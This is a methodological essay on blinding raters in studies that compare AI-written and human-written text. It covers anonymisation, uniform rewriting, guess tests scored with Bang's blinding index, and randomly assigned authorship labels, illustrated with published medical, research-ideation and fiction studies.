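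1. Generate the texts and take them as they come. Settle the prompt in advance, open a new chat for each question and keep the first answer. Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026), in *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, did this with 40 parents' questions about a childhood bleeding disorder, which a volunteer put to three free chatbots. Researchers who want more than one answer per question can collect several and draw from them at random. Human texts need the same rule. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, give an idea of what picking can do. Their program generated thousands of research ideas and chose 49, which expert reviewers scored at 4.85 out of 10 overall. When one of the researchers chose 49 by hand from the same pool, the score was 5.34. Ideas by human experts scored 4.68. Selection is legitimate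 if the system under study includes it, but the report has to say so.

2. Strip whatever names the author. That includes bylines, logos, signatures, the citation markers that some chatbots add, and phrases such as "as an AI" or "in my clinic". Delete as little as possible. From "As an AI, I can't examine your child, so call a doctor if the fever lasts", the advice to call a doctor must stay. If raters are supposed to judge the references, put all of them into one citation style instead of removing them. Keep a list of every deletion.

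3. Put all texts into one template, and give it to the human writers and the model before they start. Si and colleagues' template had fields for the title, problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A template that comes later does less. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, gave 90 chatbot answers about recovery from spinal surgery the same font, spacing and heading style, but left each model's own lists and headings in place. Raters who knew that one chatbot likes bullet points could still have recognised it.

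4. Match the length. In Kara and Işık's study, ChatGPT's answers averaged 294 words, while those of the two other chatbots averaged 462 and 445. Even with a shared template, the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. The best remedy is to ask everyone for the same range of words. Cutting a text afterwards removes claims, and some of those may be the wrong ones.

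5. Give each text its own random code. Dinç and colleagues labelled the answers Q01_A, Q01_B, Q01_C and so on up to Q40_C, with A always standing for GPT-5.3-mini, B for Gemini 3 Flash and C for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who recognised Gemini once had recognised it 40 times. Even a reviewer with no idea what B was could learn to expect good answers from it. Gemini did get the highest mean score, 32.8 out of 35 against 30.6 and 30.0, and nobody can tell whether the letters contributed. Dinç and colleagues describe the method candidly as hiding the models' names but not their style. A code such as "K7Q2", drawn afresh for each text, would have avoided the problem. File names and document properties need the same care.

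6. Shuffle the texts, in a different order for each rater, so that tiredness and growing strictness do not fall on one source. AI and human texts should be mixed. Si and colleagues also made sure that every reviewer got at least one of each, which lets the analysis allow for reviewers who are strict with everybody.

7. Keep the key, the list that links codes to sources, from the raters and from whoever prepares the forms. Kara and Işık chose raters from outside their team, who had not written the questions and did not know the hypothesis. But one author submitted the prompts, collected and reformatted the answers, assigned the codes and held the key. He did not rate anything, and the second author checked his formatting, yet he could have treated one model's answers more kindly without noticing. It is safer if one person generates and codes the texts, a second formats them knowing only the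 codes, and a third holds the key until the last score is in.

Some features that reveal the source cannot be removed because they are what the study compares. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 models answered 150 questions in English and Chinese. The raters did not see the models' names, but they could see the language of each answer. They were also two of the paper's authors and had translated the questions, so they knew what the study was about.

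Seeing both languages could bias the raters' understandability scores more than their accuracy scores, because each question had a known yes-or-no answer that left little room for judgment about accuracy. The only language difference in understandability that remained after the statistical checks was a lower score for DeepSeek's English answers. A general preference for Chinese would have lowered the English scores of all 11 models, so it can't explain this difference by itself. For more protection, a team could give each language to separate raters who don't know about the other one. It would then have to check that neither group was stricter, for instance by having bilingual raters score a sample of both.

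### Rewriting every text into one style

Even after all seven steps, raters may still identify the source from the prose. Si and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite every research idea, human or AI, in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two apart were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The rewriting can also change what the text claims. "Take up to four tablets a day" may become "take four tablets a day", which turns a limit into an instruction. "May cause drowsiness" may become "causes drowsiness". Rewriting can also remove errors that researchers added on purpose. If they change the number of storeys in a description of the Leaning Tower of Pisa from eight to nine, the rewriting model may change it back without flagging the correction.

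In Si and colleagues' study, one of the researchers read every rewritten human idea and confirmed that nothing was missing. This is more than many teams would do, but that researcher knew which ideas were human, and the paper mentions no such check for the AI ideas. If the rewriting had made vague AI proposals more precise, this check would not have caught it.

A fuller audit uses the claim-by-claim method:

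1. Fix the rewriting instruction on practice texts, then apply it to every text from both sources. The rewriting model should not be the one that wrote the AI texts, since it may leave its own prose almost untouched while changing the human texts heavily.
2. Split each original and each rewritten version into claims. A checker who does not know the source marks every original claim as kept, altered or lost, and looks for claims that appear only in the rewritten version.
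3. Compare the altered, lost and added claims with the reference standard, to see whether the rewriting created an error or removed one.
4. Count these changes separately for AI and human texts. A second checker repeats a sample.

The separate counts matter because the same treatment can affect the sources differently. Suppose each source supplies 40 texts with 20 claims each, and the rewriting neither adds nor drops any claims.

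| | False claims before | Corrected | Introduced | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts (800 claims) | 40 (5%) | 12 | 4 | 32 (4%) |
| AI texts (800 claims) | 160 (20%) | 40 | 8 | 128 (16%) |

The rewriting has shrunk the accuracy gap from 15 points to 12. The editor can restore the altered claims by hand. If some changes remain, the study needs one accuracy figure for the originals, to show how accurate the authors were, and another for the rewritten versions, to compare with the readers' scores, because the readers saw those versions. Kara and Işık similarly measured readability on the unmodified answers and gave raters the reformatted ones.

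When a model rewords every text, raters can also no longer compare how two authors write, only their ideas or facts. That suited Si and colleagues, who wanted to know whose ideas were better. A newspaper that wants to know whose match reports read better should keep the original wording and accept that some raters will guess the source.

### When more than the blinding changes

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) collected ratings with and without blinding, which is a direct way to measure its effect. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated their satisfaction with answers to real treatment dilemmas from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, which is designed for medicine. They used eight five-point questions on qualities including reliability, clarity and length. They gave 75 ratings knowing that the answers came from AI and 75 without knowing the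 source.

The median overall score was 4.0 in both conditions, with a p-value of 0.90. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none, so the data contain no sign of a difference. Because a good deal else changed between the conditions besides whether the physicians knew the source, we can't conclude that knowing it made no difference to them.

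| | Unblinded ratings | Blinded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who prompted the AI | The physician, with up to ten questions per dilemma | A trained researcher |
| Dilemmas | 25 | 25 different ones |
| Format | As the AI produced it | Similar layout, length and style |
| When the physician rated | After each session with the AI | On receiving four answers at once, one of them by a human |
| Stage of the study | Always first | Always second |
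| Relevant citations, among those that existed | 99% | 86% |

The first of these differences is the most serious. Physicians who write their own prompts can ask follow-up questions until the answer fits their patient, and may also grow fond of an answer they have worked for. Both would raise the unblinded scores. If they raised the scores by 0.3 points and knowing that AI had written the answer lowered them by 0.3, the two medians would be the same. The citations suggest that the answers differed in quality, although most of that gap came from GPT-o1. The second stage also had advantages, such as the tidier format, and nobody can work out the net effect afterwards.

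Ben Shitrit and colleagues mostly read their result as a comparison between answers that physicians obtained themselves and answers that somebody else obtained for them. The study is better suited to that comparison, but it still doesn't isolate the effect, because the physicians knew the source of only one set of answers. Ben Shitrit and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemmas also differed. The study was small, and they calculated that it could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more if scores varied widely, or a quarter of a point or more if they varied less.

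A cleaner version would keep the texts the same. Each physician would write prompts for some dilemmas and then rate the answers a colleague had obtained for other dilemmas, since people recognise their own conversations. The rating form would name the AI system for a random half of the answers. All answers would have the same format, and the named and unnamed ones would appear in mixed order. Any difference in average ratings between the two groups beyond chance would then be due to the name.

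The blinded stage also included 25 answers that human researchers had written without AI. The physicians rated these higher than the AI answers for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall medians were equal. However, the physicians knew that exactly one answer in each set of four was human. Raters should not be told this, because it encourages them to look for the human answer.

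### What blinded raters still cannot see

In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, hiding the AI's name from the physicians did not expose invented citations. About 65% of the papers that GPT-o1 cited did not exist, but the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers.

Si and colleagues' work on research ideas shows how far a well-blinded score can be from the thing it is meant to predict. For the 2024 study, 49 experts in language technology each wrote an idea, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Another panel of 79 experts, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed them without knowing the source. They gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to put down to chance. (The model is long out of date, so this is not a measure of what AI can do now.)

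The reviews gave some reason for caution. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups' verdicts on the best and worst ideas matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The overall scores were correlated with ratings of excitement and novelty, but had almost no correlation with ratings of feasibility.

In their second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned a human or an AI idea on it, then spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Afterward, 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

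| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' on every measure, by more than chance would easily explain. The human ideas scored higher afterwards, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be luck.

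Part of the fall may also be luck. The AI ideas in this second study started with unusually high scores for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 compared with an average of about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas started slightly low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. When scores are this unreliable, groups that start unusually high or low tend to score closer to the average when rated again. If the first study's averages are used as the starting point, the AI ideas still fell about 1 point more than the human ones, compared with 1.8 in the published figures.

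Poor execution does not seem to be the reason. The reviewers judged both kinds of project equally faithful to the original idea, and the quality of the code was the same. Some AI proposals were too ambitious to carry out in full. One planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the results, and a reviewer of the proposal called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained about the change. The same thing happened to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

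The larger reason is that the first reviewers had no results. Several wrote that a proposal would make a good paper if the experiments worked, and scored it on that assumption. The second panel could see whether the experiments had worked, and also spot weak comparisons and high computing costs that weren't apparent from the proposals.

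## Testing whether the raters could tell the source

A guess test shows whether the blinding worked. Researchers compare the raters' guesses about who wrote each text with the key.

The simplest result is the percentage of correct guesses, compared with the percentage expected by chance, which is 50% for two equally common sources and 33% for three. But very different raters can get the same percentage. With two sources, raters who think people wrote nearly everything will be right about most human texts and wrong about most AI texts, so they will average about 50%, the same as raters who guess at random.

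### Bang's blinding index

Medical researchers often score each group separately, using an index that Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. In a study of writing, the groups are the AI texts and the human texts.

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

If raters can't answer "don't know", the index is twice the share of correct guesses minus one, so 80% correct gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The index is 1 when every guess is right, 0 when half are right, and −1 when every guess is wrong. Here are four invented results, each with 100 guesses about AI texts and 100 about human texts.

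| What the raters do | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Overall correct | Index, AI texts | Index, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Call nearly everything human | 20 | 20 | 50% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Recognise most texts | 80 | 20 | 80% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Mix up the two kinds | 20 | 80 | 20% | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Adding the two indices shows whether raters can separate the groups. The sum is 0 in the first two rows, where they can't, and far from 0 in the last two, where they can. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives a real example from acupuncture. All 42 patients who had real treatment guessed correctly, an index of 1, which taken alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham treatment also thought it was real,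 an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone believed the same thing, so belief could do little to separate the groups. In the simulations in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016), this pattern and random guessing distorted results least.

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but advise against relying on either. With two options and no "don't know", 0.2 corresponds to 60% correct. In one of their invented cases, 15 people in each group guess correctly and 85 say they don't know. Both indices are 0.15, which is below the strict limit, even though everyone who guessed was right. A study should therefore publish the counts.

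A large test can also detect a leak too small to worry about. In a trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues re-scored, cardiologists guessed whether AI or a human sonographer had made the first reading of a scan. They were right 1,130 times, wrong 845 times and undecided 1,520 times. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, both clearly above 0 and well below the limits.

### Recognising 98.5% of the answers

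*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models answer questions about mouth cancer better when they can retrieve passages from the German treatment guideline. Three surgeons scored the answers. In the first round, the system with the guideline cited it in 89% of its answers, while the others cited sources of this kind in 6% to 25%, so hiding the systems' names did little to conceal which answers came from the system with the guideline.

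For a second round, the researchers used a program to delete all such citations and checked 50 answers by hand to make sure no medical content had been lost. The same surgeons scored the cleaned answers and guessed which had drawn on the guideline. They were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, an index of about 0.97. Vollmer and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, but with only about 22 wrong guesses, neither group's index can be much below 0.94.

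Length was at least one obvious clue that remained. Answers averaged 484 words without the guideline and 264 with it. The answer written with the guideline was longer in only 4% of pairs, so anyone comparing both answers to a question could have identified it about 96% of the time by choosing the shorter one.

The surgeons may also have recognised the answers from systems with guideline access because those answers were better. They had the guideline's own answer in front of them, and a text based on the guideline would resemble it. That resemblance could explain both a high score and a correct guess, and the score might be fair. The test can't distinguish this from prejudice in favour of those systems. It would have helped to ask the surgeons how they guessed the source of each answer.

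### Scoring far below chance

In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and human specialists write therapy exercises for invented patients who were distressed by imagined flaws in their appearance. Three clinicians rated the exercises, believing that trainees had written them. The researchers then told the clinicians that AI had written some of the exercises and showed them 18 pairs of texts, one by the AI and one by a specialist for the same patient. The clinicians correctly identified the AI text in 17 of 54 attempts (31.5%), an index of about −0.37.

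| | Correct | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 of 18 | +0.11 |
| Rater 2 | 6 of 18 | −0.33 |
| Rater 3 | 1 of 18 | −0.89 |

A negative index can mean that a rater could tell the texts apart but mixed up their sources. A rater who can see no difference gets about half the pairs right. Rater 3 got only 1 of 18 right, and random guessing would do that badly only about once in 14,000 tries. Something must have separated the two texts in nearly every pair, and the rater attributed it to the wrong source. Some studies nevertheless treat a negative index as good blinding. *Effect of electroacupuncture on metabolic level and quality of life*, for example, counts any negative score as a success.

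Mistaken beliefs about a text's source can bias scores as much as correct ones. If rater 3 had held these beliefs while scoring and disliked AI, they would have scored the specialists' texts lower. The cover story makes that unlikely, because the clinicians first heard about the AI after they had finished rating.

Rater 3's score of 0 out of 18 may have had nothing to do with the writing. The AI text was always at the top of the screen, so a rater who habitually chose the lower text as the AI one would have got every pair wrong. Putting the AI text on top in a random half of the pairs would have ruled this out. The other raters were right in 16 of 36 attempts, which is compatible with chance. Jonathan and colleagues are suitably cautious about the result. In an earlier study by the same group, which used GPT-4 and exercises for obsessive-compulsive disorder, raters recognised 67% to 94% of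 the AI texts.

### Thirty guesses are too few

For *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists score answers from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. Afterwards each orthodontist saw 30 of the answers again and named the model or chose "unsure". They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. Ozcan and Allaf compared these rates with a chance rate of 33% and concluded that the blinding had worked.

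A 95% interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result like this. A simple version adds and subtracts a margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(share correct × share wrong ÷ number of guesses)

For the third orthodontist, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 30) = 0.18, so the interval runs from 29% to 65%. It includes 33%, but a rater who recognised nearly half the answers for certain and guessed the rest would score 65%. The result is therefore too imprecise to distinguish good blinding from poor blinding. All three orthodontists scored above 33%. Together they were right about 42% of the time, and if each made 30 guesses, the interval for all 90 runs from 32% to 53%.

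The true intervals may be wider, because the 42% and 38% figures probably leave out some guesses. No whole number out of 30 gives either percentage. The researchers may have excluded the "unsure" answers. If they instead counted "unsure" as wrong, the chance rate was below 33%. For example, a rater who is unsure about 6 of the 30 answers and guesses randomly on the other 24 will get about 8 right, or 27%.

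An overall percentage can also hide one recognisable model. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice the length of the other two models' answers. If raters recognised 80% of Gemini's answers and 28% of each other model's, the overall figure would still be only 45%. Ozcan and Allaf should have reported the guesses for each model separately.

If raters guess at random between two sources, a study needs about 96 guesses per group for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, or 0.2 on Bang's index, and about 384 for a margin of 5 points. These figures assume that the guesses are independent, but each rater usually relies on the same habits from one guess to the next. A study therefore gains more by adding raters than by collecting more guesses from the same ones.

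### Who can recognise AI text

In many published tests, people guessed the source little better than chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but only 2 of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50%.

That count may understate how well people do the task, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each one judged. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but an interval based on two people runs from about 33% to 100%, so their result does not count as better than chance. Group averages also hide any individuals who are good at the task.

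Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found readers who could tell AI-written text from human-written text. The readers, who got no training or feedback, judged English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. In the first test, which used articles by GPT-4o, readers with more experience of language models were much more accurate.

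| | AI articles recognised | Human articles called AI | Index, AI texts | Index, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who did not use language models for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Five people who often did | 93% | 4% | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Both groups of raters were confident, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, so confidence is a poor guide to whether blinding worked. Over five tests with 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong only once. Paraphrasing the AI articles with a model did not fool them.

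Individual readers were less dependable. One of the five recognised 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a human. The result of a guess test therefore applies only to the model and readers tested. The five readers also aren't typical. Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly.

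Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also tested how well people can do at best. Nineteen researchers and practitioners who worked with language models judged texts in nine languages and were right 87.6% of the time on average. They did no better than chance on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, but identified every text correctly in several sets of news stories. Most tests showed a human text next to an AI one, which seems to be easier than judging a text alone. If raters score texts one at a time, the guess test should also show them one at a time.

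These tests used models from 2024, so they don't measure how well people recognise the latest ones. But a panel of doctors or editors may now include several people who use language models every day. Researchers should ask raters how often they use these models and report the guesses of frequent users separately.

Replacing human raters with a model judge does not solve the problem. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that leading models recognise AI text about as well as specialised detectors and can often name the company whose model wrote it. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, also identified AI-generated ideas with 90% accuracy, so rewriting every text in one style may not hide the source from a model judge.

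### Do raters like what they think a person wrote?

Researchers often also compare scores according to which source raters guessed. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) gave 43 Swedish mental health clinicians letters that readers had sent to a newspaper. Each letter came with a published expert reply and a reply from a customised version of GPT-4. The clinicians rated both replies, guessed who had written them and said which they preferred. They guessed correctly 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

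| Mean score out of 5 | AI reply | Expert reply | Believed AI | Believed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

The actual source made little difference to the ratings, and that small difference favoured the AI. Replies the clinicians believed an expert had written scored up to 1.7 points higher than those they believed an AI had written, and in 93.55% of cases the clinicians preferred the reply they attributed to an expert. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward experts.

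The same figures could arise without any such bias if the clinicians could not tell who wrote each reply and credited the one they liked better to the expert. They would then almost always prefer the reply they attributed to the expert. Because the AI replies scored slightly higher, they would also guess wrong slightly more than half the time. The clinicians did guess correctly only 45% of the time, but that is too close to 50% to count as evidence by itself.

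Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found signs of this reverse path in an experiment by Porter and Machery. 230 people read five poems by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5, without being told which were which. They rated how good each poem was on a seven-point scale, then guessed whether a human or an AI wrote it. For the same person and the same poem, each extra point went with 11.5 percentage points more "human" guesses. The link was equally strong for AI and human poems, so it can't come just from readers recognising the famous poets and liking them.

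Readers gave their ratings before their guesses, so the recorded guess could not have changed the rating. But they may have formed a suspicion while reading, especially as the consent form had told them that the study was about authorship. Other groups in the same experiment show that belief can also affect liking. People told that a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people told that an AI had. Among the readers who had to guess, poems they believed to be human scored 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI. The similar size of the two gaps doesn't show that they have the same cause, and Chen and colleagues say their data can't settle which of belief and liking affected the other.

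If readers are more likely to guess "human" when they like a text, a result near chance can also hide real recognition. Readers called 61% of the AI poems human and 55% of the human poems, which gives indices of −0.22 and +0.10. They also rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher. If each rating point adds 11.5 percentage points to "human" guesses, liking alone would have put the AI poems about 13 points ahead, but they were only 6 points ahead. Perhaps readers did detect signs of AI writing, but their preference for the AI poems hid the effect. This estimate is rough because the 11.5 figure comes from comparing readers of the same poem and may not hold between poems.

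### When to ask

If raters guess before they score, the question makes them think about AI, and they may then choose scores that fit their guess. In one study in Ramos's review, people who were warned that their conversation partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no warning. If raters guess after they score, the guess may reflect the score. Changing the order may not remove the link between ratings and guesses. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures in which half the participants rated first and half guessed first, and the order made no difference to that link.

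Raters' guesses after scoring also don't show what they believed while scoring. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people compared passages about moral questions before anyone mentioned AI. When the researchers asked who had written the passages, only seven people (2.5%) suggested that some were not by humans. Most thought undergraduates had written them. A forced choice between "human" and "AI" would not have shown how few people raised the possibility of a non-human author themselves.

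It is best to divide the job between two groups:

1. The raters score all the texts without hearing about AI, if the ethics committee allows it. After the last score, they answer an open question about who they think wrote the texts. This shows whether they suspected anything.
2. A separate group of guessers, recruited in the same way, sees the same texts in the same format and never scores them. They guess the author of each text, choose "don't know" if they have to, and say what gave it away. Nobody tells them how many texts are by AI.

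In their study of medical answers, Shekar and colleagues asked people other than the raters to guess the source. Guessers who are looking for AI will probably notice more than raters who aren't, so their accuracy is likely to overstate how often the raters could tell. The guessers may still attribute texts they like to people, but their guesses can't influence the scores. The guesses also show which texts are easy to recognise, so the researchers can check whether AI texts score differently when most guessers got the source wrong. A difference could have another cause, though, because the easily recognised texts may also be worse.

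### When blinding has failed

The worst response is to throw out the correct guesses and analyse the rest, because this can create a false difference in quality. Suppose AI and human texts are equally good, and raters can't tell them apart but credit whatever they like to a person. Half the texts of each kind score 5 and get the guess "human", and the other half score 3 and get the guess "AI", so both kinds average 4. Removing the correct guesses leaves only the AI texts that scored 5 and the human texts that scored 3, which makes the AI texts look two points better. Adjusting the scores statistically for the guess is also risky. If raters guess "human" because a text is good, the adjustment removes part of a real difference in quality.

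Vollmer and colleagues responded better by publishing the failure and no longer basing causal claims on the surgeons' scores. They gave most weight to the records of what the system had retrieved, which raters could not influence. For 92% of questions, the five retrieved passages included the right part of the guideline, which shows that the search worked but not that the answers were correct.

To assess correctness, Vollmer and colleagues relied mainly on a model judge from a company whose models were not in the study. It compared each answer with the guideline's and found invented or contradictory claims in 42% of answers without the guideline and 4% with it. On the five-point accuracy scale, its scores put the benefit of the guideline at 0.64 points, close to the surgeons' 0.61. Vollmer and colleagues point out that this agreement can't show that the judge was unbiased, because the surgeons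 had recognised the source of nearly every answer. The answers the judge scored also had the same difference in length, and adjusting for it reduced the benefit to 0.48 points.

A team in this position can also use what the guessers said to find the clue, remove it if it isn't part of what the study compares, and start again with new raters. Vollmer and colleagues used the same three surgeons for both rounds, and by the second round the surgeons had already scored hundreds of answers to the same questions. Their average score for the original guideline system rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between rounds. The average for all the answers in the second round was 4.41, so the surgeons had probably become more generous to every system.

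Sometimes a clue to the source, such as writing style, is part of what the study compares, so researchers can't remove it. Raters' guesses about the source then can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of their beliefs about its author, because raters choose their own guesses. But researchers can randomly assign the author label shown with each text.

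## Assigning authorship labels at random

Psychologists changed the names on texts long before language models existed. In 1968, Philip Goldberg asked women students at an American college to rate articles. Half the students saw a given article under a man's name and half under a woman's, and on the whole the articles scored higher under the man's. The words were the same, so only the name or chance could explain the gap.

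Studies of AI text randomly assign readers to see labels such as "written by AI" or "written by a person". This spreads readers who dislike AI, readers who skim and readers who would recognise AI prose without a label roughly evenly across the groups.

### What each form can estimate

The simplest design gives different readers the same text under different labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used four short messages about public policy written by GPT-4o. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

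This design measures a label effect but not a source effect, because it includes no human-written message for comparison. The same limit applies when people wrote all the texts. In a 2019 study that Mitrevska and colleagues describe, Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either AI or people. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* reports a penalty for stories with an AI label even when people had written them. Such results show how readers respond to the label. A model might have written better or worse profiles, but adding readers to the Airbnb study could not measure that difference, because it included no model-written profiles.

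An AI-label penalty measured only on human text may also be too high for AI text, since Kim, Lee and Park found that the penalty was larger for articles written by people than for those written by AI.

To measure both effects, researchers need text written by people and text written by AI. In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl split the work into two studies. They first asked 294 Germans to evaluate information on flu vaccination from AI and from medical experts, then tested the effect of disclosing the author in an experiment with 1,029 people. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) tested both effects together. Participants read answers by people or by AI, and a random half were told the true author. Participants tended to prefer the AI answers, but this preference was much weaker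 when they knew the source.

In a third approach, readers see an AI text and a human text side by side, with true labels, no labels or reversed labels, and choose the better one. Reversing the labels changes the label on both texts at once, so researchers can't tell from the choice whether readers avoided the AI label or were drawn to the human one.

| Texts and labels | Label effect | Source effect |
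|---|---|---|
| AI texts only, under different labels | For AI text | None |
| Human texts only, under different labels | For human text | None |
| Both kinds, each with its true label or none | Effect of honest disclosure on each kind | From the unlabelled texts |
| Both kinds, each under both labels | For each kind | Under each label |
| Pairs with true, absent or reversed labels | As a shift in choices | From the unlabelled pairs |

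Each text should appear about equally often under every label, and no reader should see the same text twice. If the best texts happened to carry the human label more often, their quality would look like an effect of the label.

### When each reader sees one text

Wang and colleagues showed a news article about a universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults. The article scored 0.163 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale when a notice at the end named ChatGPT as the author. Gallegos and colleagues found no clear effect of authorship labels on accuracy ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated their messages at 63.5 with the AI label, 64.8 with the human label and 63.9 with no label.

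A small sample can't explain the conflict between the studies. A penalty of 0.163 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 4% of the range, or 4 points out of 100. In the American study, the 95% interval for the effect of the AI label compared with no label runs from −2.7 to +2.0, which excludes a penalty that large. Three differences between the studies seem more important.

- The British article imitated a BBC News page. Readers who saw no notice could easily assume that a BBC journalist had written it, so the notice replaced a trusted author with ChatGPT. The American messages came with no such clue.
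- The American label described the AI as an expert trained in US policy. The British one said only "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".
- The Americans knew AI better. About 39% of them used a chatbot at least once a week, whereas 53% of the British readers who answered a question about generative AI had heard at most a small amount about it.

Some direct evidence supports the third explanation. Wang and colleagues gave a random half of their readers a short introduction to generative AI before the article. The penalty was 0.160 points smaller in that half, at roughly 0.08 points compared with 0.24 for the other readers. The smaller penalty is equivalent to about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which the American data can't rule out. Wang and colleagues had expected the introduction to make the penalty larger, and they suggest it may have made AI seem more normal.

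Results for fiction look just as contradictory, largely because of sample size. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) analysed ratings from 254 Americans who each read one of two stories, about 200 words long, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 under a human author's name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. All these differences could be due to chance.

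In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report sixteen experiments with 27,491 people. Readers gave creative writing lower scores when they thought an AI model had written or helped write it. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, puts the average drop at 6.2%. ChatGPT wrote all the samples, so the result shows how labels affect ratings of AI-written text only.

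A 6.2% fall would lower 4.72 to about 4.43. Todasco and Cesare's figure of 4.52 is close to that, and the 95% interval for their comparison of the two labels runs from about 0.64 lower to 0.24 higher under the AI label. Their study therefore doesn't contradict the larger one. It was too small to detect a penalty of this size, as they acknowledge.

The label had a far larger effect on how much work readers thought the story took. For the same 200-word story, readers typically estimated 148 minutes of writing under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. Readers who assumed more effort also enjoyed the story more, even within the group that saw the AI label. This link may run in either direction, since people who enjoy a story may conclude that it took longer to write.

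The average can also be near zero when readers react in opposite ways. Among Todasco and Cesare's readers, those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under a human name, while those with a high opinion of AI showed no such gap. Researchers should therefore ask readers about their attitudes to AI, preferably before showing them a label, because the label could change their answers.

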